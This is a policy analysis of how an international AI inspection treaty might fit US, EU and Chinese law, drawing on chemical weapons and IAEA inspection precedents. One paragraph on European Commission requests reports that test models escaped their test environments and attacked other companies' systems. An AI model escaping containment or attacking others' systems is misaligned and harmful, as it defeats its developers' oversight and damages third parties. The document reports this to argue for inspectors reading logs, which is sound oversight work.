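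Source-code clauses could matter if other countries joined the inspection regime. Suppose Canada required American companies to open their training code to the international inspectorate before selling a model there. The USMCA exception covers a party's own regulator, and it is unclear whether the inspectorate would count or whether routine review of every model is "specific", as the exception requires. Canada could get around the first problem by having its own regulator demand the code and bring in the inspectors as experts. The clause may not cover weights, because a long list of numbers is neither source code nor, in any natural sense, an algorithm.

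### The European Commission's requests

The European Commission already has legal power to examine American models. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation, including details of how they built the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, "including source code", if the answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, and limits authorities to requesting what is strictly necessary. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

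The Commission used these powers within weeks to question AI developers. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the questions covered how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. A separate set of questions, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), some of the recipients were Chinese, so the Commission is questioning companies from both countries in the hypothetical inspection.

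Lawyers describe the force of these requests differently. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls them formal and legally binding, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies must answer, but risk a fine for silence only after a second request. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's date of 24 August fits better with Euractiv's report of the 26th.

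The companies did answer. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about test models that had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. Written questions can't uncover what the companies don't know, which is a fair argument for letting inspectors read the logs.

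The Act also leaves out some of the models that treaty inspectors would most want to examine. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out and affected the EU market. Even on that reading, the Act would not cover a powerful model that stayed inside the laboratory.

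European officials cannot enter a building in San Francisco without American consent, but they can restrict a model in Europe, and no source-code clause between the EU and the United States prevents this. A laboratory is in one respect better off with the Commission than with an international inspectorate, because EU law makes the Union liable for damage that its institutions and staff cause in their work. A company whose secrets leaked from the Commission could at least sue in the EU's courts.

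### The biological weapons protocol

American companies' fears for their secrets have already contributed to the failure of one inspection agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The talks collapsed after the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations on 25 July 2001 that Washington would not accept the draft, even with amendments. One of his reasons was the risk to confidential business information.

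US drug companies had lobbied on the protocol for years through their trade association, PhRMA. They feared that a visitor could learn from a production line, or from a microbe in a sample, what had taken them years to develop, and that a mistaken accusation would ruin a company's reputation. They particularly opposed routine visits.

People disagree about how much this mattered. Those who blame industry point out that the American position closely followed PhRMA's on several issues. But by 2001 the negotiators had made many concessions, and the draft would have let the host control how much visitors saw on a routine visit. European governments supported the protocol even though their drug companies had the same kind of secrets.

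Mahley also argued that inspectors would not catch cheats, because a weapons programme can use ordinary equipment, and that visits would endanger American biodefence work. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret US biodefence projects, including one that had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The administration was also turning away from other international agreements that year. Industry probably did more to weaken the draft than to defeat it.

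A US administration that wanted to keep inspectors away from its military AI models could likewise cite the companies' trade secrets, and the other side would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

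## How US law was changed to admit chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets an international body inspect private chemical plants to check that nobody is making them. No other agreement has come closer to what an AI inspection regime would require of American companies. The drug industry fought the biological weapons protocol, but the chemical manufacturers' main trade association helped negotiators design the Convention's inspections and supported ratification. Even so, foreign inspectors did not enter a private American plant under the Convention until three years after the United States ratified it.

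The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, and Schedule 3 contains substances such as phosgene that industry uses in bulk. Companies that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals must declare what they do with them, and inspectors make routine visits to check the declarations. Some plants that make ordinary organic chemicals are also open to inspection, because their owners could convert them to make weapons. If one member state suspects another of cheating, it can request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not.

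### The Senate's conditions

The Senate consented to the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. Supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions, the Arms Control Association reports, and had dropped five others that would have blocked ratification. The next day, President Clinton's *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) gave the certifications the Senate had demanded, and the United States ratified.

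Several of the conditions that the U.S. Senate (1997) imposed on the president would probably reappear in any debate over an AI treaty:

- If an owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant.
- No sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- Nothing in the Convention obliges the United States to weaken its export controls.
- The Convention requires nothing that the Constitution forbids, "as interpreted by the United States".

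Under another condition, if the president finds that an OPCW employee deliberately disclosed an American company's secrets and caused it a loss, he must tell Congress within 30 days. The OPCW's director-general then has about nine months to waive the employee's immunity. If he doesn't, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution until he does or until the company is satisfied. The Senate capped that contribution at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, so the United States could initially withhold at most about $12.5 million a year. Losing that much may have mattered to a small organisation like the OPCW, but a leading AI laboratory could lose far more from one leaked training method.

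### From notice to entry

Congress took another 18 months to write the conditions into law. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* made the State Department the national authority for the Convention and barred any inspection the department had not authorised.

A routine inspection begins when the OPCW notifies the State Department. The department must give the plant's owner written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice includes the reason for choosing the plant and the inspectors' names and titles. The government must then ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason".

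If the owner refuses, the government applies to a judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the owner present. Among other things, it has to show that the Convention covers that kind of plant and that the OPCW chose the plant by the proper method, which for lower-risk plants is a weighted random draw. It also has to state what the inspectors will look at and when. In these requirements, Congress spelled out the neutral inspection plan that the Supreme Court wanted in the Barlow case. If the application meets the requirements, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant.

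For a challenge inspection without consent, the Act requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An accusation from another government might not establish probable cause. The Convention allows for this by letting a host country consider its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access, so a judge's refusal to issue a warrant would not necessarily violate the treaty. The accusing government would probably still treat it as a refusal by the United States.

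An owner who keeps out inspectors who have a warrant commits an offence punishable by up to a year in prison. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 for each day the obstruction lasts. A large AI developer could pay that for years with little effect on its finances, so an AI law would need much larger fines or would have to rely on the threat of prison and on court orders, which the 1998 Act also provides.

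American officials escort the inspectors throughout. One escort must be an FBI special agent, presumably to watch for espionage, and none may come from the Environmental Protection Agency or OSHA, the workplace safety agency. Without this exclusion, a plant manager might have refused consent for fear that the visit would reveal an unrelated pollution offence. An AI laboratory would have similar worries about officials investigating it over copyright or competition.

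The president can also object to individual inspectors. The Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, requires him to give great weight to any reasonable belief that a person would pose a risk to the "national security or economic well-being" of the United States. No court may review his objection. The Convention lets states reject names from the OPCW's list in advance, but not just before a visit. If an AI agreement had the same rule, the United States could remove the Chinese and Russian members from the six-person team before it was formed. China could remove the Americans from the matching team, and each country would then have to rely on inspectors from third countries.

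### What the company may hide

For higher-risk plants, the government and the OPCW negotiate a facility agreement in advance. It lists the areas, equipment, computers and records that inspectors may and may not see. The owner can take part in the preparations and, as far as the Convention allows, watch the negotiations. This would suit an AI laboratory well, since its lawyers could classify the code under export law before the agreement was signed rather than after inspectors had arrived.

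Unless a facility agreement or a warrant sets the limits, inspectors may examine anything on the premises that bears on compliance. But the Act excludes several kinds of record, including financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data, unless the Convention requires access to them. This does little to hinder chemical inspectors, who mostly check what a plant produces. At an AI laboratory, however, nearly everything inspectors would want is research data. If Congress copied this list unchanged into an AI law, inspectors might get the chip inventory but not the training code or the logs.

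Companies have to do much of the work of protecting their own secrets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* warns that BIS escorts will not treat information as confidential unless the company has identified it. It suggests covering equipment, blacking out irrelevant parts of records, logging off computers and planning a route that avoids sensitive areas. The leader of the American escort team decides whether a request to see something is reasonable. Routine visits are normally limited to 96 hours for Schedule 2 plants and 24 hours for Schedule 3 plants. A day is long enough for inspectors to check a stock ledger, but not to read the code behind a frontier model.

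The Convention has a Confidentiality Annex, which limits what the OPCW may collect and how its staff handle it. Inspectors put only facts relevant to compliance in their reports, and the host can point out equipment or documents that are sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. That may be long enough to protect an AI training method, which competitors may have found or overtaken by then, but perhaps not a chip design still in development.

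The Act backs this up with prison terms of up to five years for officials who wilfully disclose protected business information, compared with one year under the ordinary Trade Secrets Act. Congress extended the rule to OPCW employees. It also exempted the information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which a competitor might have requested a copy. An OPCW employee's immunity could still block a prosecution, so the Senate wanted a way to press the director-general to waive it.

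### Who pays for a leak

Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. A company harmed by a breach would have had little chance of recovering anything from the organisation, so Congress made the United States pay compensation instead.

A company that believes an inspector took its secrets must first give the State Department a year's notice. The department uses that year to seek redress by diplomacy or other means. If that fails, the company can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government may not plead sovereign immunity. The company has to present initial evidence that an inspector's act or omission caused the unauthorised disclosure or taking of its information. The government then has the burden of disproving the claim.

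This shift helps companies a good deal, because a company can rarely show what an inspector told anyone. The court must consider, among other facts, "the emergence of technology elsewhere" within a reasonable time after the inspection. If a foreign firm starts using a similar process a year after the visit, that counts in the inspected company's favour.

In AI, this test would produce many plausible but unfounded claims. Laboratories hire each other's staff, read the same papers and often arrive at the same technique within months of each other. If the government had to prove that a rival did not learn a method from an inspector, it would lose some cases it deserved to win, and the awards could be very large. Congress might well copy the compensation scheme for AI but leave the burden of proof with the company, or cap the awards.

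The Act also requires the government to recover what it has paid. If an inspector acted on behalf of a foreign state and that state refuses to reimburse the government, the government can sue it. An inspector whose leak cost the government money faces sanctions for at least ten years, including blocked assets, as does any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years without American arms sales, economic aid and some exports, unless the president waives the penalties or the country pays in full. The State Department must also refuse visas to the inspector and the inspector's spouse and young children. American companies can sue foreign firms that unlawfully acquired or used their property as a result of an inspection.

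These threats would probably best deter an inspector with a career to protect, or a company that sells in the United States. They would deter China less, since it already cannot buy American weapons or many advanced chips.

### The exception for inspectors in export law

Because the Senate had insisted that the Convention did not weaken export controls, inspectors still needed permission under the EAR to see controlled technology. In May 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, widened an existing licence exception, GOV. Its rule, *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention; Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1999), took effect the day it was published. The agency skipped the usual advance consultation because the rule concerned military and foreign affairs.

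Licence Exception GOV covers both the OPCW and the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, but its terms are broader for the OPCW. The June 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* covers only "commodities or software" for the IAEA's official safeguards work. For the OPCW, it also covers controlled technology relating to an inspection site, including technology that foreign inspectors see there or hear about in conversation.

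| What the exception permits | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Sending equipment and software to the organisation | Yes, apart from some sensitive and encryption items | Yes, apart from some military items |
| Sharing technology for training inspectors | No | Yes |
| Releasing technology that inspectors see or hear about at a US site | No | Yes |
| Using knowledge gained in the United States on work abroad | No | Yes, for official inspection work |

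The last row covers knowledge that inspectors take home from the US, which can require a separate licence under the ordinary rules. The OPCW paragraph lets them apply "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the U.S." to situations abroad. An inspector can therefore write her report in The Hague and use what she learned at an American plant when she inspects one in India. The permission covers only official inspection and verification, and only while inspectors strictly protect business information, so it does not let her use that knowledge to advise a chemical company in Shanghai.

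If BIS wrote a paragraph in the same words for an AI inspectorate, the Chinese and Russian inspectors could see processor technology related to the site without the licence they would need today under ECCN 3E002. The exception does not distinguish between inspectors by nationality for this purpose, except for some military items. A paragraph modelled on the IAEA's would be nearly useless for the same visit. It would let an American supplier send monitoring equipment to Vienna, but would not let anyone explain a chip design to the inspectors. It would probably not cover a copy of model weights either, since BIS classed them as technology when it controlled them.

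BIS could adopt the OPCW wording for AI as quickly as it did in 1999, and withdraw it as quickly.

The exception does not affect the ITAR, which the State Department administers. In 1999 the State Department controlled all but five of the Schedule 1 chemicals as defence articles. Under the inspection regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), nobody may divulge ITAR-controlled technology to the inspectors without US government authorisation, and the company must identify such technology to the escorts "if known". BIS's current handbook has the same policy and also applies it to national security information.

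Inspectors therefore see the least of the technology behind the most dangerous chemicals. They can still do their job, because they don't have to learn how to make a Schedule 1 chemical to check how much of it a site made and where it went. Someone inspecting an AI laboratory would have more trouble finding out whether it had adapted a model to guide weapons, because the restricted data might be the only evidence of the model's purpose.

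### Three years late

The OPCW began inspecting US military chemical weapons sites in June 1997, within weeks of the Convention entering into force. Inspections of private plants took much longer to begin because the government needed new legislation to open them, whereas it could already open its own depots. After Congress passed that legislation in October 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999) proposed detailed rules in July 1999. The version that the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) adopted took effect on 30 December.

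The United States sent its first industry declarations in March 2000 and hosted its first industry inspection that May, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006). The Convention had called for initial declarations within 30 days of its entry into force, so the American declarations were nearly three years late. The Bureau acknowledged that by the time American plants opened to inspectors, the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections elsewhere, some at foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A three-year delay is tolerable for an industry whose plants change slowly, but in AI it would leave the models that an agreement was meant to restrain several generations old.

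The inspections became routine once they began. The Bureau of Industry and Security had hosted 67 by February 2006, and it held a ceremony to mark the hundredth around the start of 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) put the pace at about one a month and counted 84 visits by American officials to help plants prepare.

No company is publicly known to have won compensation for secrets lost in one of these inspections, and the OPCW's commission for confidentiality disputes has apparently never had to settle one. The president still has to tell Congress each year about inspections on US territory, under the U.S. Code's *Annual report on inspections*, and the report must name any company that claims to have lost trade secrets. The lack of known cases is encouraging but hard to interpret, because part of the report is classified and a company may never find out that a competitor learned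 something from an inspector.

In 2019, internal OPCW documents about its investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria, reached the press, and an inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. The documents concerned a politically disputed finding and had no commercial value. In 2018, the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers who they said had tried to hack into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. The 1998 Act compensates companies for what OPCW staff do or fail to do, so if hackers stole an inspection report, the company would have to argue that careless security was a failure by the staff. An inspectorate that held the weights of frontier models would be a much more attractive target than one that holds production records for solvents.

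### The exemptions and their critics

Critics of the Act have focused on provisions that narrow what the United States accepted in the Convention. Section 307 lets the president deny any inspection that he determines "may pose a threat" to national security. The Convention gives states no such right; only the OPCW's executive council can stop a challenge inspection, by a three-quarters vote. Congress also wrote the Senate's ban on sending samples abroad into law. It exempted companies from reporting or routine inspection for mixtures containing less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

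The critics argue that a country with something to hide can now cite the American example when its president refuses a visit on security grounds or its government keeps samples in laboratories it controls. India is the country most often said to have followed the United States with its own sample ban. Foreign governments also had reason to complain of a double standard, because the United States had pressed for intrusive inspections during the negotiations.

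Defenders of the exemptions reply that the Convention might not have passed the Senate without them. The conditions on samples and warrants were part of the deal, and the Convention would have failed if eight senators had switched their votes. Defenders can add that the sample ban still allows analysis, since inspectors can test samples on site and the OPCW has certified laboratories in the United States. And no president is known to have used section 307.

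The last point is weaker than it seems, because there have been few occasions when the power could have mattered. Routine visits to declared commercial plants seldom threaten national security. A challenge inspection of a secret site would test the power, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, no challenge inspection had taken place anywhere when BIS wrote it. The critics' prediction is also untested, since nobody knows how many challenge inspections states chose not to request because they expected a refusal.

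Both exemptions would do more damage to an AI agreement. A ban on sending samples abroad would become a ban on sending weights, code or training data to the inspectorate, so all testing would have to happen in American buildings. Inspectors might accept that if they could bring their own equipment. A presidential veto would be harder to accept, because most leading laboratories now do some government work and a president could find a security reason to refuse almost any visit. China would insist on the same power. A narrower clause could limit the veto to named military sites, or require the host to offer other evidence of compliance whenever it refused a visit.

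### How China admitted the same inspectors

China also joined the Convention in April 1997 and made the inspections lawful mainly through administrative rules. In December 1995, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that require companies handling controlled chemicals to report to the authorities and accept official supervision. A national office deals with the OPCW and accompanies its inspectors. The secrecy law then in force already let officials approve the disclosure of a state secret to foreigners in advance, so China seems not to have needed a special exemption for chemical inspectors. Like any host, it can also use the Convention's own rules to protect unrelated secrets.

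Chinese officials say their country has hosted several hundred inspections. Some took place at sites where Japanese forces abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War, so the total does not measure visits to private industry and cannot be compared directly with the American figures.

For the matching team at the Chinese AI laboratory, this precedent is useful but limited. It shows that Beijing can regularly admit foreign inspectors, including Americans, to commercial sites without first rewriting its secrecy law. But officials must approve each disclosure that involves a state secret beforehand. A Chinese laboratory director who opened a file without that approval could not confidently rely on the treaty as a defence, and she would have no equivalent of the American licence exception.

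## How the United States admitted nuclear inspectors and excluded its secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors ask for access to any site in the United States, and Congress later narrowed that right by statute. The United States wrote the limits into the text of a later agreement with the IAEA, the Additional Protocol. The US government alone decides which sites, information and activities are too important to national security for the agreement to cover. Congress didn't have to relax any secrecy law, because inspectors would see only what the government had already decided to show them.

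### Why the United States volunteered

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have no such duty. This exemption could have put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage, since inspections cost money and can expose trade secrets. In 1967 President Johnson promised to open American civil plants to inspection too. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, wrote in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that this offer was critical to getting countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty. An agreement called the Voluntary Offer put the promise into effect in 1980.

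After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it close to buildings that the IAEA was inspecting. The Agency's members responded in 1997 with a model protocol, under which states declare more of their nuclear work, including some research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also make visits called "complementary access", usually with 24 hours' notice. The United States signed its own version on 12 June 1998. It contains the whole model text and adds protections for national security.

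### Exclusion and managed access

Three provisions of the US protocol let the host limit what inspectors see.

| Provision | What it protects | What the host may do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1.b, the national security exclusion | Activities of "direct national security significance", and related places and information | Leave them out of the declaration, refuse entry or forbid a measurement | The United States, but not non-nuclear-weapon states |
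| Article 1.c, managed access for national security | The same | Let inspectors in but restrict what they see | The United States, but not non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Article 7, ordinary managed access | Trade secrets, safety, physical security and information that could help spread nuclear weapons | Let inspectors in but restrict what they see | Every state with an Additional Protocol |

In practice, the government uses the exclusion mainly when it draws up its declaration, so inspectors may never learn that a site exists. It uses managed access during a visit. *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 2004) gives the example of unclassified civil work at an installation that also does secret work. The hosts can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors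 into certain areas. If these measures keep inspectors from doing their job, the United States must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way, a duty it doesn't have when it uses the exclusion.

Linton Brooks, who then headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, told the committee that the United States could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation" and that the IAEA had no right to question it. He added that it was not a "national inconvenience exemption". But nobody outside the US government can enforce that limit, and the department whose secrets are at stake decides whether to invoke the exclusion.

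In April 2002 the US ambassador to the IAEA, Kenneth Brill, wrote to the Agency that his government would make "full and repeated use" of these rights. The United States would declare only unclassified activities, and only those where it could give inspectors enough access to verify the declaration. The Agency did not reply, and the Senate committee's staff found no sign that it objected. A declaration compiled this way is very likely to pass inspection, but it does not show inspectors what the government left out.

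### Consent, warrants and short notice

Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006. The law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, closely follows the chemical weapons law, including the owner's right to refuse entry. To get an administrative warrant after a refusal, the government must show either that it chose the location under a neutral plan or that specific evidence gives probable cause to believe the owner's report was wrong or incomplete. This is somewhat easier on the government than the chemical law, which requires a criminal warrant to investigate a suspicion without the owner's consent.

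Inspectors already at a nuclear site can request access to another part of it on two hours' notice or less, which leaves little time to get a warrant. For these requests, the law allows entry without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment permits. A court might accept such entry at a heavily regulated nuclear plant, but less readily at an AI data centre.

For places that the Commerce Department regulates, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary Access* (2008) gives the owner four hours to consent before the department seeks a warrant. An American team accompanies the nuclear inspectors, who need the team's permission to take away any document, photograph or sample. They normally can't see research data unless the company has reported the data or the head of the team decides that they need to. If an AI law used these rules, inspectors normally couldn't see a laboratory's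 training code unless the laboratory had declared it in advance or the head of the American team decided that they needed to.

### Sampling, secrecy and security reviews

Environmental sampling is among the IAEA's most revealing techniques. Inspectors wipe a surface or collect soil or water, and a laboratory tests the samples for traces of nuclear material. A few particles can show that someone enriched uranium in a building years earlier, even if the owner did not declare it.

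The 2006 law bans such sampling in the United States unless the president reports to Congress that it is necessary to improve the Agency's ability to detect secret activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state and will not expose anything of direct national security significance. Under the U.S. Code, "setting a good example" does not count as a reason, even though the United States joined the agreement largely to set an example.

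For an AI inspector, the closest equivalent to a wipe would be rerunning a sample of logged jobs or testing the weights with her own questions. Both can reveal things the host did not choose to declare, so they are valuable to the inspector and likely to face a similar ban.

Congress exempted what companies report from the Freedom of Information Act, but did not give them a compensation scheme like the one for chemical companies. The Senate committee had heard that the IAEA had a consistently good record of protecting American information, and much of what companies declare under the protocol is fairly general. AI laboratories would have far more to lose, and would probably ask for the chemical industry's terms.

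Every agency with a security interest in a location must examine it before the government declares it to the IAEA. At least 60 days before the declaration, the president must send Congress the list of locations with reasons and certify that the agencies have protected any sensitive information. Later additions and removals require the same notice. If Congress applied this rule to the chip register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the other side would learn of each change two months after it happened. The president must also reassess the security of declared sites at least every five years, which is far too seldom for a laboratory that may start secret government work at any time.

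The law also bars nationals of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism from entering the United States to inspect. Iran is on that list, so the Canadian member of the team could not come if she still held Iranian citizenship. The rule does not cover the Chinese and Russian members, but the United States has three months to reject any inspector the IAEA proposes and can withdraw its acceptance later. This gives the host more control over who comes than the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

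### Controlled technology during a visit

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, IAEA inspectors may see ITAR technology only with prior US government authorisation, much as in chemical inspections. The company must identify this technology as soon as practicable after it learns of the visit, and it may learn less than a day ahead.

The provisions on the scope of access contain no similar rule for technology controlled under the EAR. A company that consents to a visit agrees to show any relevant area, item or record, with exceptions only for ITAR information and national security. A lawyer could read that as permission to show EAR technology. But Licence Exception GOV covers only goods and software for the IAEA, not technology, so a cautious company would check whether it needed a licence before explaining a controlled process to a Chinese inspector.

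Nuclear know-how often falls under separate rules, 10 CFR Part 810. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* explains that Part 810 controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance. The energy secretary has given some activities a general authorisation, so companies need not apply. Other activities need a specific authorisation.

Part 810 does not seem to exempt the IAEA outright, but the general authorisations in section 810.6 appear to cover activities that implement the 1977 safeguards agreement, as long as they involve no sensitive technology such as enrichment methods. On that reading, a fuel manufacturer could explain its process to inspectors without applying for permission, but an enrichment company would need specific permission or would have to keep the sensitive part out of view. A careful company would still ask the Energy Department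 to confirm that visits under the later Additional Protocol, which supplements the 1977 agreement, qualify.

### Ten years from signature to force

President Bush sent the protocol to the Senate in May 2002, nearly four years after the United States had signed it. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in March 2004 by 19 votes to 0, and the full Senate consented later that month. Congress took until December 2006 to pass the implementing law. An executive order of February 2008, reproduced in the U.S. Code, required the agencies to write their rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) on 31 October, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, published its rule in the Federal Register (2008) on 23 December. The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009.

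Senate opposition can explain little of this delay. The administration had decided to have its laws, rules and security arrangements ready before the protocol took effect. Seven departments and agencies worked on the preparations, which probably accounts for part of the first four years. Officials had studied the vulnerability of ten Energy Department facilities in 1999 and 2000, but by 2004 they considered the studies' assumptions out of date and had to revisit them. A Commerce Department official told senators that the protocol would not enter into force until his department had published its rules and the government had assessed every sensitive location on the list.

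The protocol set no deadline for the United States to bring it into force, so the government could take ten years to prepare without breaking any obligation. It had ratified the chemical weapons treaty before it was ready, and then missed that treaty's deadline for declarations. Preparing first is more orderly, but an AI agreement that took even five years to enter into force would begin with a list of sites and models that no longer mattered.

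### How often inspectors come

The NRC reports that between 1980 and 2005 the IAEA inspected 13 NRC-licensed facilities under the older agreement: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects to dilute highly enriched uranium. The Senate committee reported in 2004 that every IAEA inspection in the United States since 1993 had taken place at the US government's request, to monitor surplus weapons material.

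Since 2009, the NRC has contributed several hundred entries to the US declarations under the protocol. There seems to be no public total of complementary access visits, so it is unclear how often inspectors have used this new right. The Agency's choices under the older agreement give a rough idea of its interest. Hanks's *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations* lists five facilities that the Agency had selected. Four of them, an enrichment plant and three fuel factories, came under a separate protocol that mainly requires reports. The main inspection agreement covered only the fifth, a government store for nuclear material in South Carolina.

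The NRC says the IAEA usually picks facilities that trade internationally, that help it improve its methods for use elsewhere, or that the US government has asked it to inspect. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it means inspectors have rarely tested the American arrangements with a reluctant host.

### Whether the exclusion would work for AI

The exclusion did little to hinder the IAEA. Everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and was allowed to keep them. The Senate committee wrote that there was "little, therefore, for the IAEA to discover here". The visits were meant to show other countries that the United States accepted the same burdens for its civil industry, and to help inspectors practise, rather than to check whether the American declaration was complete.

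The protocol may have achieved that purpose. Brooks argued that fewer states would have accepted their own protocols if the United States had not accepted one. By 2018, according to the NRC's *Additional Protocol*, 133 countries had one in force. But 39 already had one in force by March 2004, almost five years before the United States did, so the US signature was apparently enough for many of them.

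An AI agreement would have a different purpose, because China would want to know whether the United States was training a forbidden model anywhere. The most likely place for one would be a site that the US government had excluded from inspection. The United States would have the same worry about China. Inspectors could confirm every number in the declared chip register and still not know how much computing power lay outside it. If chip makers' sales records showed how many chips had gone to excluded sites, inspectors could narrow that gap, but they still would not know what those chips were doing.

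The boundary would also be harder to draw for AI. Nuclear weapons work mostly happens at known government sites, separate from commercial reactors. But private companies make the most capable AI models, and government agencies use copies of them for secret work. A commercial model that the NSA director had chosen for classified testing would almost by definition have "direct national security significance". If an AI agreement used the wording of Article 1.b, a president could lawfully exclude the models the agreement was written to control.

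Still, this kind of clause got the protocol through the Senate committee without an opposing vote, whereas the chemical weapons treaty divided the Senate. Negotiators of an agreement limited to declared commercial data centres might accept such an exclusion to secure ratification, provided that nobody treated the agreement as proof that the other side was not building something in secret.

### States without an exclusion

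Non-nuclear-weapon states have neither of the Article 1 rights. They must declare all their nuclear material in peaceful use, and they can protect trade secrets and other sensitive details only through Article 7. Managed access under that article must still let the Agency do what is needed to give credible assurance that a place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The host can cover a machine, for example, but it must let inspectors establish by some means that the machine is not part of a weapons programme. The main exception for these states is a narrow one for material in uses such as submarine reactors, and they must arrange it with the Agency.

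These rules are closer to what an AI agreement would need, because they are meant to detect secret work, but they are also much harder for a powerful state to accept. The United States and China have never accepted them for their own nuclear programmes, and each would be asking the other to accept something similar for AI.

A government may disobey a duty to open every site. Good Morning America reported in May 2026 that Iran had not let IAEA inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires Iran to open them. But other governments could identify the refusal as a violation, and at that spring's conference on the treaty the United States called Iran a "prolific treaty violator". A state with an American-style exclusion could legally keep inspectors out of the same kind of site.

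## China's state secrets and counter-espionage laws

The matching team, which includes Americans, makes its five requests at a private laboratory in China. The laboratory's director has to consider two statutes. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in February 2024, protects classified information. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers some unclassified information as well.

### How information becomes a state secret

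Under Article 2 of the secrets law, a matter that bears on national security and interests becomes a state secret only when someone classifies it by legal procedure. Article 13 lists the fields that state secrets can come from: major state decisions, defence, foreign affairs, the economy and society, science and technology, and state security and criminal investigation. It also includes anything else the national secrecy administration designates. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the original broad definition.

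Science and technology is the field of state secrets most relevant to an AI laboratory. China's 2015 rules on scientific secrets cover knowledge whose leak could reduce the country's international competitiveness in science and technology. An unpublished method for training a better model would easily fit that description.

The law has three levels of secrecy, which depend on how much damage a leak could do.

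| Level | Damage from a leak | Normal maximum term | Who may classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (*juemi*) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and those they authorise |
| Highly secret (*jimi*) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus city-level bodies and those they authorise |
| Secret (*mimi*) | Some | 10 years | The same as for highly secret |

In each organisation, the head or someone they name approves each classification. They work from detailed lists, which the national secrecy administration writes alone or with the central ministries. The law requires officials to publish these lists only "within the relevant scope", so an outsider may not be able to check whether a training method is listed.

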